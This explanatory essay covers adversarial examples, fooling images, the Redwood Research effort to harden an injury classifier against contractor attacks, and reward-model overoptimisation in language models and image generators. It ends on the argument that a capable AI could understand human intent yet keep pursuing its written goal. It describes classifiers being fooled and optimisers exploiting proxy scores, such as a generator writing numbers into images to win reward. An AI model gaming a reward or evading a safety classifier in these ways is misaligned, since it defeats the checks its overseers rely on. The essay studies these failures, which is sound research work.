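2. To lower the score as much as possible, one darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight.
3. A pixel with weight *w*ᵢ then lowers the score by ε|*w*ᵢ|, and none of these reductions cancel out.
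4. With *n* pixels and a mean absolute weight of *m*, the total reduction is ε*mn*.

A picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01, changing each pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can move the score by 65,536 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 2.6. A smile that scored 2, a probability of 88 per cent, could drop to about −0.6, a probability of 36 per cent. In a picture of only three pixels, the same change could move the score by only about 0.0001.

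The arithmetic also explains why random noise does so little. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01. The constructed change is 256 times as effective, although no pixel has moved any further. (The advantage is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with resolution.)

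Many neural networks are nearly linear over short distances, though not overall, and this is enough for the formula to work. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a network that misclassified about 1 per cent of ordinary handwritten digits. With ε at 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits easy to read, the network got 89.4 per cent of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

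### High scores for unrecognisable images

In all these cases a person sees the same digit or smile as before, but the recogniser changes its answer. A molecular smiley face is a different kind of input because it does not start from a photograph of a person. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced inputs more like it. They started with random images, altered them at random, and kept any altered image that a network scored higher for some category than all earlier ones.

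A search for images that would fool a network trained on handwritten digits soon produced what looked like television static, which the network classified as particular digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. AlexNet, which had learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool with static, and the search reached 99 per cent confidence for only 45 categories. The search did much better when it generated regular patterns, reaching a median confidence of 88 per cent across all the categories. People could not recognise most of these pictures, but they could often see a connection once they knew the label. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background.

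Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the search only had to produce the features that distinguish a category from the others, not the rest of the object. A classifier of this type divides all possible images among its categories, so the region it assigns to starfish can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image can lie deep inside that region and far from every photograph. The recogniser that measures only mouth curvature and skin accepts an exaggerated, skinless mouth for the same reason.

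These images are still an imperfect comparison for a smiley face, because the search fitted them to a particular network. A second AlexNet that differed only in its random starting weights gave the same label to 64 per cent of them, but only 6 per cent received at least 99 per cent confidence from both networks. A smiley face drawn without reference to any network should be less likely to get an extreme score than one that a search has adjusted.

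AlexNet is also an old network that misclassifies more than 40 per cent of ordinary test photographs. Better classifiers may be harder to fool in this way, but *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still found a long tail of overconfident answers in standard models.

### Predictive features that people do not use

The linear argument explains how small changes can add up, but not why a network would give weight to patterns that people find meaningless. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns do predict the label.

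*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive, so it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a network for using either kind, since both improve accuracy.

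To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify real photographs, the researchers did the following:

1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose another category, say cat.
2. They altered the picture very slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat", and did the same for the whole training set.
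4. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. In fact it learned a good deal, as these accuracies on ordinary test photographs show, in per cent:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
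|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered towards a random category | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered towards a fixed category for each original one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row has the lowest figures but is the strongest evidence. When the new category is random, the alteration may also add faint visible features of that category, and a network could learn a little from them. When every dog is relabelled "cat", the visible features all lead to the wrong answer. A network that relied on them would classify real dogs as cats, so the trained network's correct answers must come from the invisible features.

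Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a network that already resisted small changes. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly resistant too. They concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the data, and that making a network use the features people use requires "explicitly encoding *human priors* into the training process".

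This experimental result supports Yudkowsky's claim that the labels fit more than one concept. The visible shape of a dog and the invisible pattern both predict the label "dog", and a network can score well on an ordinary held-out test by using either. The result is also relevant to Hibbard's reply that a sufficiently advanced system would recognise expressions more accurately than any human. A network could achieve that accuracy partly by using patterns that no human uses, and an adversary could then change its classification without changing the expression.

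### Bugs, fragments and overlapping features

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cited examples that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed without using non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs. They come from flaws in one particular set of weights rather than from patterns in the data that other networks would also learn.

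*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues, however, that many of these features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. There is some evidence that people notice them too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two slightly altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance. The effect was small compared with the complete change of answer in a network, but it suggests that human and machine vision overlap even on these images.

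*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different doubt, about whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just score well on the one labelling task that produced them.

The most active recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can keep only 20 features completely separate. Since most features are absent from most pictures, a network can store many more by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each feature *i* corresponds to a direction *v*ᵢ in the layer's numbers. When the network reads off feature *j*, it gets

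*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ)

where *a*ⱼ is how strongly the feature is present and the sum is interference from all the others. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "smile" by 0.05. An ordinary photograph might contain two of them at full strength, which adds a harmless 0.1 to the reading. An image constructed to contain all 100 at a strength of 0.2 adds 1, as much as a real smile. Many tiny contributions add up, as they do with pixels.

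Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as a normal picture did. Versions trained to resist attacks also showed indirect signs of less superposition. But the researchers could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network harder to attack.

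They also reinterpret the experiment with relabelled pictures. On their account, a tiny alteration activates a combination of useful features through interference, and the new network learns from that combination. The result therefore fits both theories.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found strong evidence in toy networks that superposition makes a network easier to fool, and more mixed evidence in realistic ones. When a toy network had enough room to keep every category separate, all 1,000 attempts to fool it failed. They then trained vision transformers on ten categories of photograph and forced each network to summarise a picture in a few numbers before choosing a category. With only two numbers, the overlap between categories closely predicted how an attack on one category would shift the scores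 of the others (a correlation of 0.89). With ten numbers, enough for one per category, the correlation was 0.16. The effect also appeared without this restriction when training strongly penalised large weights. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but need not be the cause in every network.

The explanations differ on whether a more capable network would be harder to fool. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, training such a network on the same labels should not stop it from using the invisible features, because they improve its accuracy. If superposition is the main cause, extra capacity could help, unless the network uses it for more overlapping features. Experiments so far support both causes but do not measure how much each contributes in a large modern network.

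### Training against small changes

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which constructs adversarial examples during training and teaches the network the right answer to them. It reduces the average error on the worst permitted alteration of each training picture, instead of on the picture itself, and recomputes those alterations as the network changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce their digit network's error on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Adding equally large random changes during training reduced the error only to 86.2 per cent, because random changes rarely produce the damaging combination. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent.

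Ten years later, researchers had better methods but had not solved the problem. They measure robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still gets right after the strongest available attacks within a fixed limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74 per cent on CIFAR-10, where the best networks classify nearly all unaltered pictures correctly. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90 per cent as networks and datasets grew. They estimated that people would also get about 90 per cent of the altered pictures right, because some of the attacks had changed a picture so much that it no longer clearly showed the original object.

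Even complete success on this measure would be little evidence that a classifier can judge molecular smiley faces correctly. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, the method copies its labels from nearby pictures, because a slightly altered smile is still a smile. A molecular smiley face has no nearby photograph to copy a label from, so a person has to label it.

Nguyen and colleagues tried supplying such labels. They put the images that had fooled a network into a new category called "fooling images", retrained the network, and searched again. They repeated this 15 times for handwritten digits, and each time they found new images that the latest network classified as digits with near certainty. But with AlexNet, a single round reduced the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88 to 12 per cent.

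That improvement came partly from learning to recognise the image generator's style. The retrained AlexNet also classified 45 of 70 pictures that people had made with the same generator as "fooling images", although they had chosen and named those pictures for what they resembled. A smile recogniser retrained on computer-drawn smiley faces might learn to reject computer drawings but still accept a carved or moulded smiley face.

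### Hunting for failures in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried a more thorough version of this defence with text. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that would avoid even a single serious failure. They used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. Given three sentences of a story, the system had to write a fourth in which no character was injured.

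One language model proposed sentences and another, the classifier, rejected any that seemed to involve injury. The initial training data were about 166,000 story excerpts, each with a proposed continuation, that people had labelled. Where labellers were unsure, the researchers counted the excerpt as injurious. They then ran three rounds of attack, adding the labelled results to the training data each time:

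1. Contractors wrote 1,492 excerpts for training, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would score below 5 per cent.
2. A language model paraphrased successful attacks, which produced 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score, which produced another 4,904.

This is a practical response to Yudkowsky's worry about cases nobody thought of, since it pays people to look for them. It made the classifier harder to fool. With the tool, the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The inputs that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as well, so training had removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

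On ordinary stories the extra training made no measurable difference. The original classifier and the final one each missed two of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in a test set of 100,033. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this low failure rate, below 0.1 per cent, to a very strict threshold. The final system rejected any continuation with a score above 0.18 per cent, which meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because there are usually many harmless ways to continue one and the system could try another.

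The classifier could still miss obvious injuries. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an article about the project, gives an example in which two lovers talk quietly in a garden, the man's eyes explode and he dies, and the sentence then turns into what reads like advertising copy. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the final threshold. Ordinary stories don't contain that combination, just as portraits don't show smiles on faces without skin.

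The team accepted that people could still beat its classifier. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team thought many short rounds of attack might have worked better than a few large ones. They also thought their instructions had encouraged the wrong examples. Contractors had to get the score as low as possible with something that still counted as an injury, so they often submitted borderline cases, which taught the classifier little about obvious violence. The paper reports that the researchers found more serious failures when they used the tool themselves.

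Some failures came from poor understanding. In one excerpt, Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs. In the continuation, the timer runs out. The classifier, which had 304 million weights, apparently failed to infer that the crate crushed her legs. A stronger model probably would infer this, so Hibbard's optimism about more intelligent systems seems justified here. The exploding eyes example is harder to explain this way, because the sentence states that the man died. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to fail less often but to remain in "qualitatively the same situation".

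For the next attempt, Ziegler suggested replacing injury with a much simpler concept. The classifier would judge whether a string of brackets is balanced, with every opening bracket properly closed. A short program can check the answer for any string, so there would be no borderline cases and no need for human labels.

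## What happens when a system optimises a recogniser's score

Redwood's contractors found the classifier's mistakes by looking for them, but a system that only searches for high scores can arrive at the same mistakes without anyone trying to fool the classifier. Hibbard's machine would be such a system. A program that generates a hundred answers to a question and keeps the one a reward model scores highest does this on a small scale.

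### Why the top scorer is usually overrated

Suppose a recogniser's score for each candidate is the candidate's true value plus a random error. Over a long list, the errors average out to about zero, but not among the highest-scoring candidates, because an error in a candidate's favour makes it easier for that candidate to score highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves. If a candidate's score is *s* above the average, its true value is on average above the average by

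*s* · V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. When the two variances are equal, half of any candidate's lead is error. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 above average, but its true value is only about 2.3 above average.

Whoever picked that candidate will be disappointed, but the search was still worth the effort, because the best of only 10 candidates would have had a true value of about 1.1. Under these assumptions, more search always helps, even if the errors are large.

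Rare, very large errors behave differently. Suppose that a recogniser scores almost every candidate perfectly, but gives a score of 10 to one kind of odd object whose true value is only average. One candidate in a million is such an object. The true values of the rest follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a system picks the top scorer, it gets these results:

| Candidates searched | Chance that an odd object is among them | Average true value of the top scorer |
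|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.0 |

The recogniser is the same in every row, and a test on 1,000 held-out candidates would almost certainly reveal no fault in it. A larger search gives better results up to about 100,000 candidates, so a developer who enlarged the search step by step would see steady improvement and then a collapse. Yudkowsky predicted this pattern for a machine that valued smiles. The numbers here are invented, and with other numbers the collapse would happen at a different point or not at all.

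Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They use the term overoptimisation for raising a learned score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving. Following Manheim and Garrabrant's earlier classification, they call the bell-curve case regressional and the failure on unfamiliar inputs extremal. In their example of the extremal kind, a reward model is trained only on cases where longer answers are better. It learns to score longer answers higher, and a system that optimises its score keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

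### An experiment with a stand-in for people

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true value of a great many outputs, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the people. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model, which had 6 billion weights, marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs.
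2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict these choices. They called these models proxies.
3. They optimised the language model's responses for a high proxy score.
4. They scored the optimised responses with the gold model.

The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward, and training gradually changes the language model's weights to increase it.

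To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far the distribution of responses had moved from the language model's original one, using KL divergence. For best-of-*n* this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where log is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. Picking the best of 10 responses moves the distribution by 1.4 nats, the best of 1,000 by 5.9 and the best of 60,000 by 10.0. They took the square root of the divergence as the distance *d*, and found that the gold score *R* followed two simple laws:

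- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The original language model has *R* = 0. The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. In both laws, α describes how quickly optimisation raises *R* at the start, and β describes how strongly the losses build up.

The best place to stop is the gold score's peak, where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), and the score returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 responses. At about 200 billion responses, the chosen response would be no better on average than the model's first response. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

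Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* law when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the law than a good fit to existing data would be, but 60,000 responses is still a modest search.

If the proxy's errors followed a bell curve, the gold score should always rise with the proxy score, so such errors cannot explain why it falls. Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall is extremal, meaning that optimisation moves the responses away from those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy score then tracks the gold score less well. They did not test this explanation separately.

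Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Contrary to what the researchers expected, a language model with 6 billion weights did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same size. On this evidence, a more capable system doesn't automatically exploit a recogniser faster, though the comparison covered only two sizes.

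The laws also allow a rough estimate of the value of continuing feedback, which Hibbard added to his design in 2004. Suppose that developers cover the distance *d* in *k* equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score under reinforcement learning is

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

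The repeated retraining therefore adds β*d* log *k*. Ten stages add about 2.3β*d*, and a hundred stages add twice as much. This benefit comes from the same part of the law that causes the decline. But Gao and colleagues derived the formula without running the experiment, and they note that it must fail when *k* becomes very large. It also assumes that people keep judging the new outputs correctly, however strange the outputs become.

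This experiment treats a gold model's scores as the truth, so it measures only how far one reward model departs from another and cannot reveal where people's labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention one such case, a robotic hand trained on human judgements of video that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. They also warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for systems that can.

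### Later tests of the laws

A system can overoptimise even without a separate reward model, for instance under direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning law to such methods, using GPT-4's comparisons as the measure of quality. The law fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models, and models that had moved less from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation, since the optimiser could still exploit other errors, and may even have made it worse.

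The most recent of these studies asks how much good a given number of human judgements can do. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which each possible response has an independent true value drawn from a bell curve. With *M* comparisons and a distance budget of *K* nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

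√min(log *M*, *K*)

The log *M* arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses. The model contains no information about any other response, so a system can do no better than pick the best of those 2*M*. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation brings no gain and only adds the risk of overoptimisation.

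They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of up to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score best-of-*n* reached at any *n* up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, the predicted curve accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in that peak, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in *M*. The fit remained good when noise reversed a third of the labels. A curve in log *M* without the square root fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The data therefore support slow growth more firmly than they support this exact formula.

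The gain grows very slowly. If it were proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent. Doubling it from there would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons, more than people could ever supply. The theory may be too pessimistic, because a real recogniser can generalise from the cases people have judged to those they haven't, but the experimental results followed the curve even on new prompts.

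A recogniser would have to meet a very strict standard to be safe under any amount of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, increasing a proxy can never reduce the true reward only if the proxy ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward does.

### Image generators tuned to please a recogniser

Developers also train image generators on learned scores, and here the errors are easy to see. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. They first learn from ordinary pictures. Reinforcement learning can then adjust them to produce pictures that another network scores more highly, such as a network that predicts how attractive people will find a picture.

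In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) tuned an image generator to draw the requested number of animals, using a vision-language model to score the pictures. The generator came to write something like the number into the picture. The vision-language model gave these pictures high scores because of the text, even when the number of animals was wrong. Much as with the smiley face, a symbol earned the reward meant for what it represents.

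More recent methods can raise scores a long way before the damage shows. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu et al., 2025) raised a generator's accuracy from 63 to 95 per cent on GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right arrangement. The pictures lost little quality or variety, but the training penalised the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. Without that penalty, training on the GenEval score lowered picture quality, and training on a learned preference score reduced variety.

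Part of the trouble can come from how the training method uses the scores. Typically, it generates a group of pictures, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04 then produce the same training signal as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) identified this as a cause of overoptimisation, because when a group's pictures are almost equally good, the generator is trained on meaningless differences in score. They had a model compare pictures in pairs and rewarded each picture for how often it won, which made training more stable.

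### The dispute over faces

People have also used image generators as evidence in the debate over whether machines can learn human values. In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component can ruin the result. For instance, a machine that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered the worry that a system might leave out one human value, such as boredom, by comparing values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but networks that learn to draw faces do not leave out the nose. Almost all the computer-generated portraits on a website she pointed to looked normal, although she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. Children forget the nose when they draw from memory, and she thought that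 forgetting boredom was a similar mistake, likely in someone who tries to write down human values by hand. A network that learns from examples makes different kinds of errors.

Grace argued that a machine's learned values need only be close enough, not perfect, because people's values differ and one person might reach different values by reflecting in different ways. She treated how close they must be as an open, quantitative question. She thought they could end up too far away if training examples were limited or if the system only pretended to have the intended values. If developers could avoid the pretence, she thought the remaining distance might be very small and would shrink with more data.

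Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was unimpressed by the portraits. He replied that he would take notice when the image a model rates as most face-like looks human. He said that when current systems are asked for the most face-like thing possible, they produce something that doesn't look much like a human face.

Others objected that this misdescribes how face generators work. A generator turns random numbers into faces that resemble those in its training data. It does not search for the greatest possible "faceness". If "most face-like" means the picture the generator makes from the most probable random numbers, the result is an ordinary face. To get a monster, somebody has to search for the picture that scores highest on a classifier, or on the part of the training system that separates real photographs from generated ones. People who want portraits have no reason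 to do this.

This objection is correct about generators, but it also weakens Grace's analogy. A generator has to produce common things about as often as they occur, whereas a recogniser of value has to rank options correctly, including any a planner proposes that never occurred in the training data. Success at generating common things is weak evidence of success at ranking options. Nguyen and colleagues' patterned "starfish" came from a classifier that was good at recognising photographs of starfish.

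Mistakes are also harder to catch in a machine's plan than in a portrait. Anyone can judge a portrait by looking at it, but a person looking at a plan can't see all its consequences. One green face in a million portraits does no harm, while one very bad plan could do more damage than a million good ones would make up for.

Grace's argument still has some force, because nobody has to build a machine that searches for the maximum. Elsewhere in the essay she argues that perfect maximisation is computationally infeasible, and that buyers will often prefer predictable systems, much as employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But the image generators above began as imitators of ordinary pictures, and their developers then optimised them against learned scores because the results sold better or tested better. The practical question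 is how much a system can optimise a score before its outputs are no longer typical enough for the recogniser to judge reliably.

### Penalising departure from typical cases

A standard formula covers everything between pure imitation and pure maximisation. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that an imitator produces *x*, and let *r*(*x*) be the recogniser's score. The developer looks for a new distribution *q* with a high average score, but charges a price β for each nat of KL divergence from *p*. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the overoptimisation laws.) The best choice is

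*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so one multiplies each probability by the exponential factor and then rescales them to sum to 1. The resulting distribution is optimal because the developer's objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between *q* and this distribution, and that divergence has its minimum, zero, when the two are identical.

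When β is very large, the exponential factor is nearly 1 for every output, so the system imitates, as Grace's face generator does. When β is close to zero, the score outweighs the probabilities, and the system produces whatever scores highest, as in Soares's test. Aouad and colleagues applied the same formula directly to samples of 8,192 responses, and the achievable gain grew with the data much as it did under best-of-*n*.

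Now suppose that an imitator nearly always produces ordinary smiles, which score 5, and produces a molecular smiley face with probability 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. The recogniser wrongly gives the smiley face a score of 10. The odds of a smiley face against an ordinary smile are then 10⁻¹² · exp(5/β), which gives these shares:

| Price β | Share of smiley faces |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 7 billion |
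| 0.5 | about 1 in 45 million |
| 0.25 | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.18 | 54% |
| 0.15 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | all but about 1 in 5 billion |

Smiley faces become more common than smiles when exp(5/β) exceeds 10¹², which happens as β falls below about 0.18. Both sides of the dispute are therefore right about the same recogniser, because its error would almost never appear in samples at a β of 0.5, while smiley faces would make up nearly all of them at 0.15. The change happens over a narrow range of β, and samples taken at 0.25 would give little warning of it, since only about one in 2,000 would be a smiley face.

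In general, the critical penalty is the gap between the two scores divided by log(1/*p*). Rarity therefore protects less than one might expect. If the smiley face were a trillion times rarer still, at 10⁻²⁴, the critical penalty would only halve, to 0.09. The size of the error matters much more. The recogniser with two features gave an extremely curved, skinless mouth a score of 39, which would raise the critical penalty to about 1.2. Layer normalisation helps because a lower ceiling on scores keeps the gap small.

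The smiley face also stands for every other overrated object. If there were a million kinds of such objects, each with a probability of 10⁻¹² and a score of 10, their total probability would be one in a million and the critical price would double to 0.36. Labelling the smiley face as negative would remove one of the million and leave the critical price practically unchanged.

### What staying typical costs

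For many purposes, it works well to set β high and accept a system that stays close to ordinary cases. Someone who wants a picture of a smiling woman, or a polite reply to a customer, wants something fairly typical, and a small amount of optimisation gives most of the benefit.

The formula, however, uses only each option's probability and score. Suppose a machine could propose a new treatment for depression that an imitator would suggest once in a trillion attempts, and the recogniser correctly gives it a score of 10. The formula would treat it exactly like the molecular smiley face, so any value of β high enough to exclude the smiley face would also exclude the treatment. A developer who wants only the treatment needs a better recogniser or some other way of checking.

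Aouad and colleagues prove that, in their bell-curve model, a system that moves *K* nats from its starting point can improve the average outcome by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples moves a system 10 nats, which limits the improvement to about 4.5 standard deviations. That would be an excellent result by ordinary standards, but it is not the kind of gain people have in mind when they hope a superintelligence will transform human life.

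A penalty may also help less than it seems to. When Gao and colleagues added one to their reinforcement learning runs, the gold score at any given distance was no better than without it. The penalty only made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping it early would. It also let the proxy score rise further for the same distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that this result may depend on the settings of the training method, and Liu and colleagues' image generator clearly benefited from its penalty. But if the finding is general, a penalty only limits how far a system goes and doesn't improve the result at any given distance. Choosing the right stopping point then requires knowing roughly where the recogniser starts to fail.

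For a machine that takes many actions, it also matters whether the penalty applies to each action or to the whole sequence. Making a one-in-a-trillion event certain requires a divergence of log(10¹²), or about 27.6 nats. The divergences of successive choices add up, so a system could reach that total over 1,000 actions with less than 0.03 nats each. Each action would look almost typical, but together they would lead to something an imitator would practically never bring about. A limit on each action is therefore much weaker than the same limit on the whole sequence, though the stricter limit rules out ambitious projects as well as dangerous ones.

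### When the top-scoring picture looks right

Soares's prediction about the most face-like image is partly a claim about classifiers, and researchers have tested it on several kinds. An unrestricted search using an ordinary classifier produces pictures that look like static or strange patterns, as he predicted. Changing either the classifier or the search gives a different result.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a classifier that had gone through adversarial training. They started from a blurry random image based on the average appearance of a category and adjusted the pixels to raise that category's score. This produced recognisable animals and objects, many of them fairly realistic, although the network had only been trained to classify images. Adversarial training makes a classifier give less weight to patterns people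 cannot see, so raising its score requires visible changes.

When a network has learned to match pictures with captions, adjusting a picture's pixels directly to raise the network's score tends to give noise. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used networks of this kind, with no adversarial training, but built the picture as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single block of colour up to full detail, and adjusted all the layers at once. Broad shapes and colours then made up much of the picture, as they do in photographs, and the result was a recognisable picture of what the caption described.

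These results support Grace's view. The networks had learned far more about how things look than the static suggested, and a suitable search could produce images that showed it. But both methods restricted the search instead of looking for the highest score among all possible images. Santurkar and colleagues stayed within a fixed distance of the starting image, and Fort and Whitaker used layers that steered the search towards images with the structure of natural ones. Much like the probability *p* in the formula, these restrictions kept the search near the kinds of picture found in the world.

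Looking right to people is also too weak a test for a smile recogniser. If a search for the highest-scoring image produced static, everyone would see that something had gone wrong. But a large, clean drawing of a smile would pass Soares's test, because people would agree that it was extremely smile-like, even though it was a smiley face rather than a real person smiling.

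## Language models that can say what people mean by happiness

A current language model can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. If asked about a galaxy full of them, it will answer that they feel nothing and that nobody wanted them. Hibbard predicted that future systems would easily make distinctions that are trivial to humans, and some people think language models have proved him right. His critics reply that they always expected a capable machine to understand people and doubted only whether it would care.

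### A machine clever enough to see its mistake

People argued about this long before machines could hold a conversation. Loosemore, who took Hibbard's side, imagined a machine whose goal is to make people happy and which plans to put everyone on a drip of a pleasure drug. The machine knows that its designers would be horrified and that almost everything people have written about happiness contradicts the plan. Loosemore thought that a machine that knew this and still went ahead would be reasoning incoherently. He expected it to make the same sort of mistake about physics or military strategy, and so never become clever enough to be dangerous.

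Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered this kind of argument in an essay titled *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He was thinking of a seed AI, a modest program that improves itself until it is superintelligent:

1. Programmers write the seed's goal at a time when they do not fully understand human values themselves.
2. The seed improves itself and eventually understands human values perfectly, including what the programmers meant.
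3. The goal they originally wrote still determines what it does.
4. Nothing in that goal tells it to do what they meant instead.

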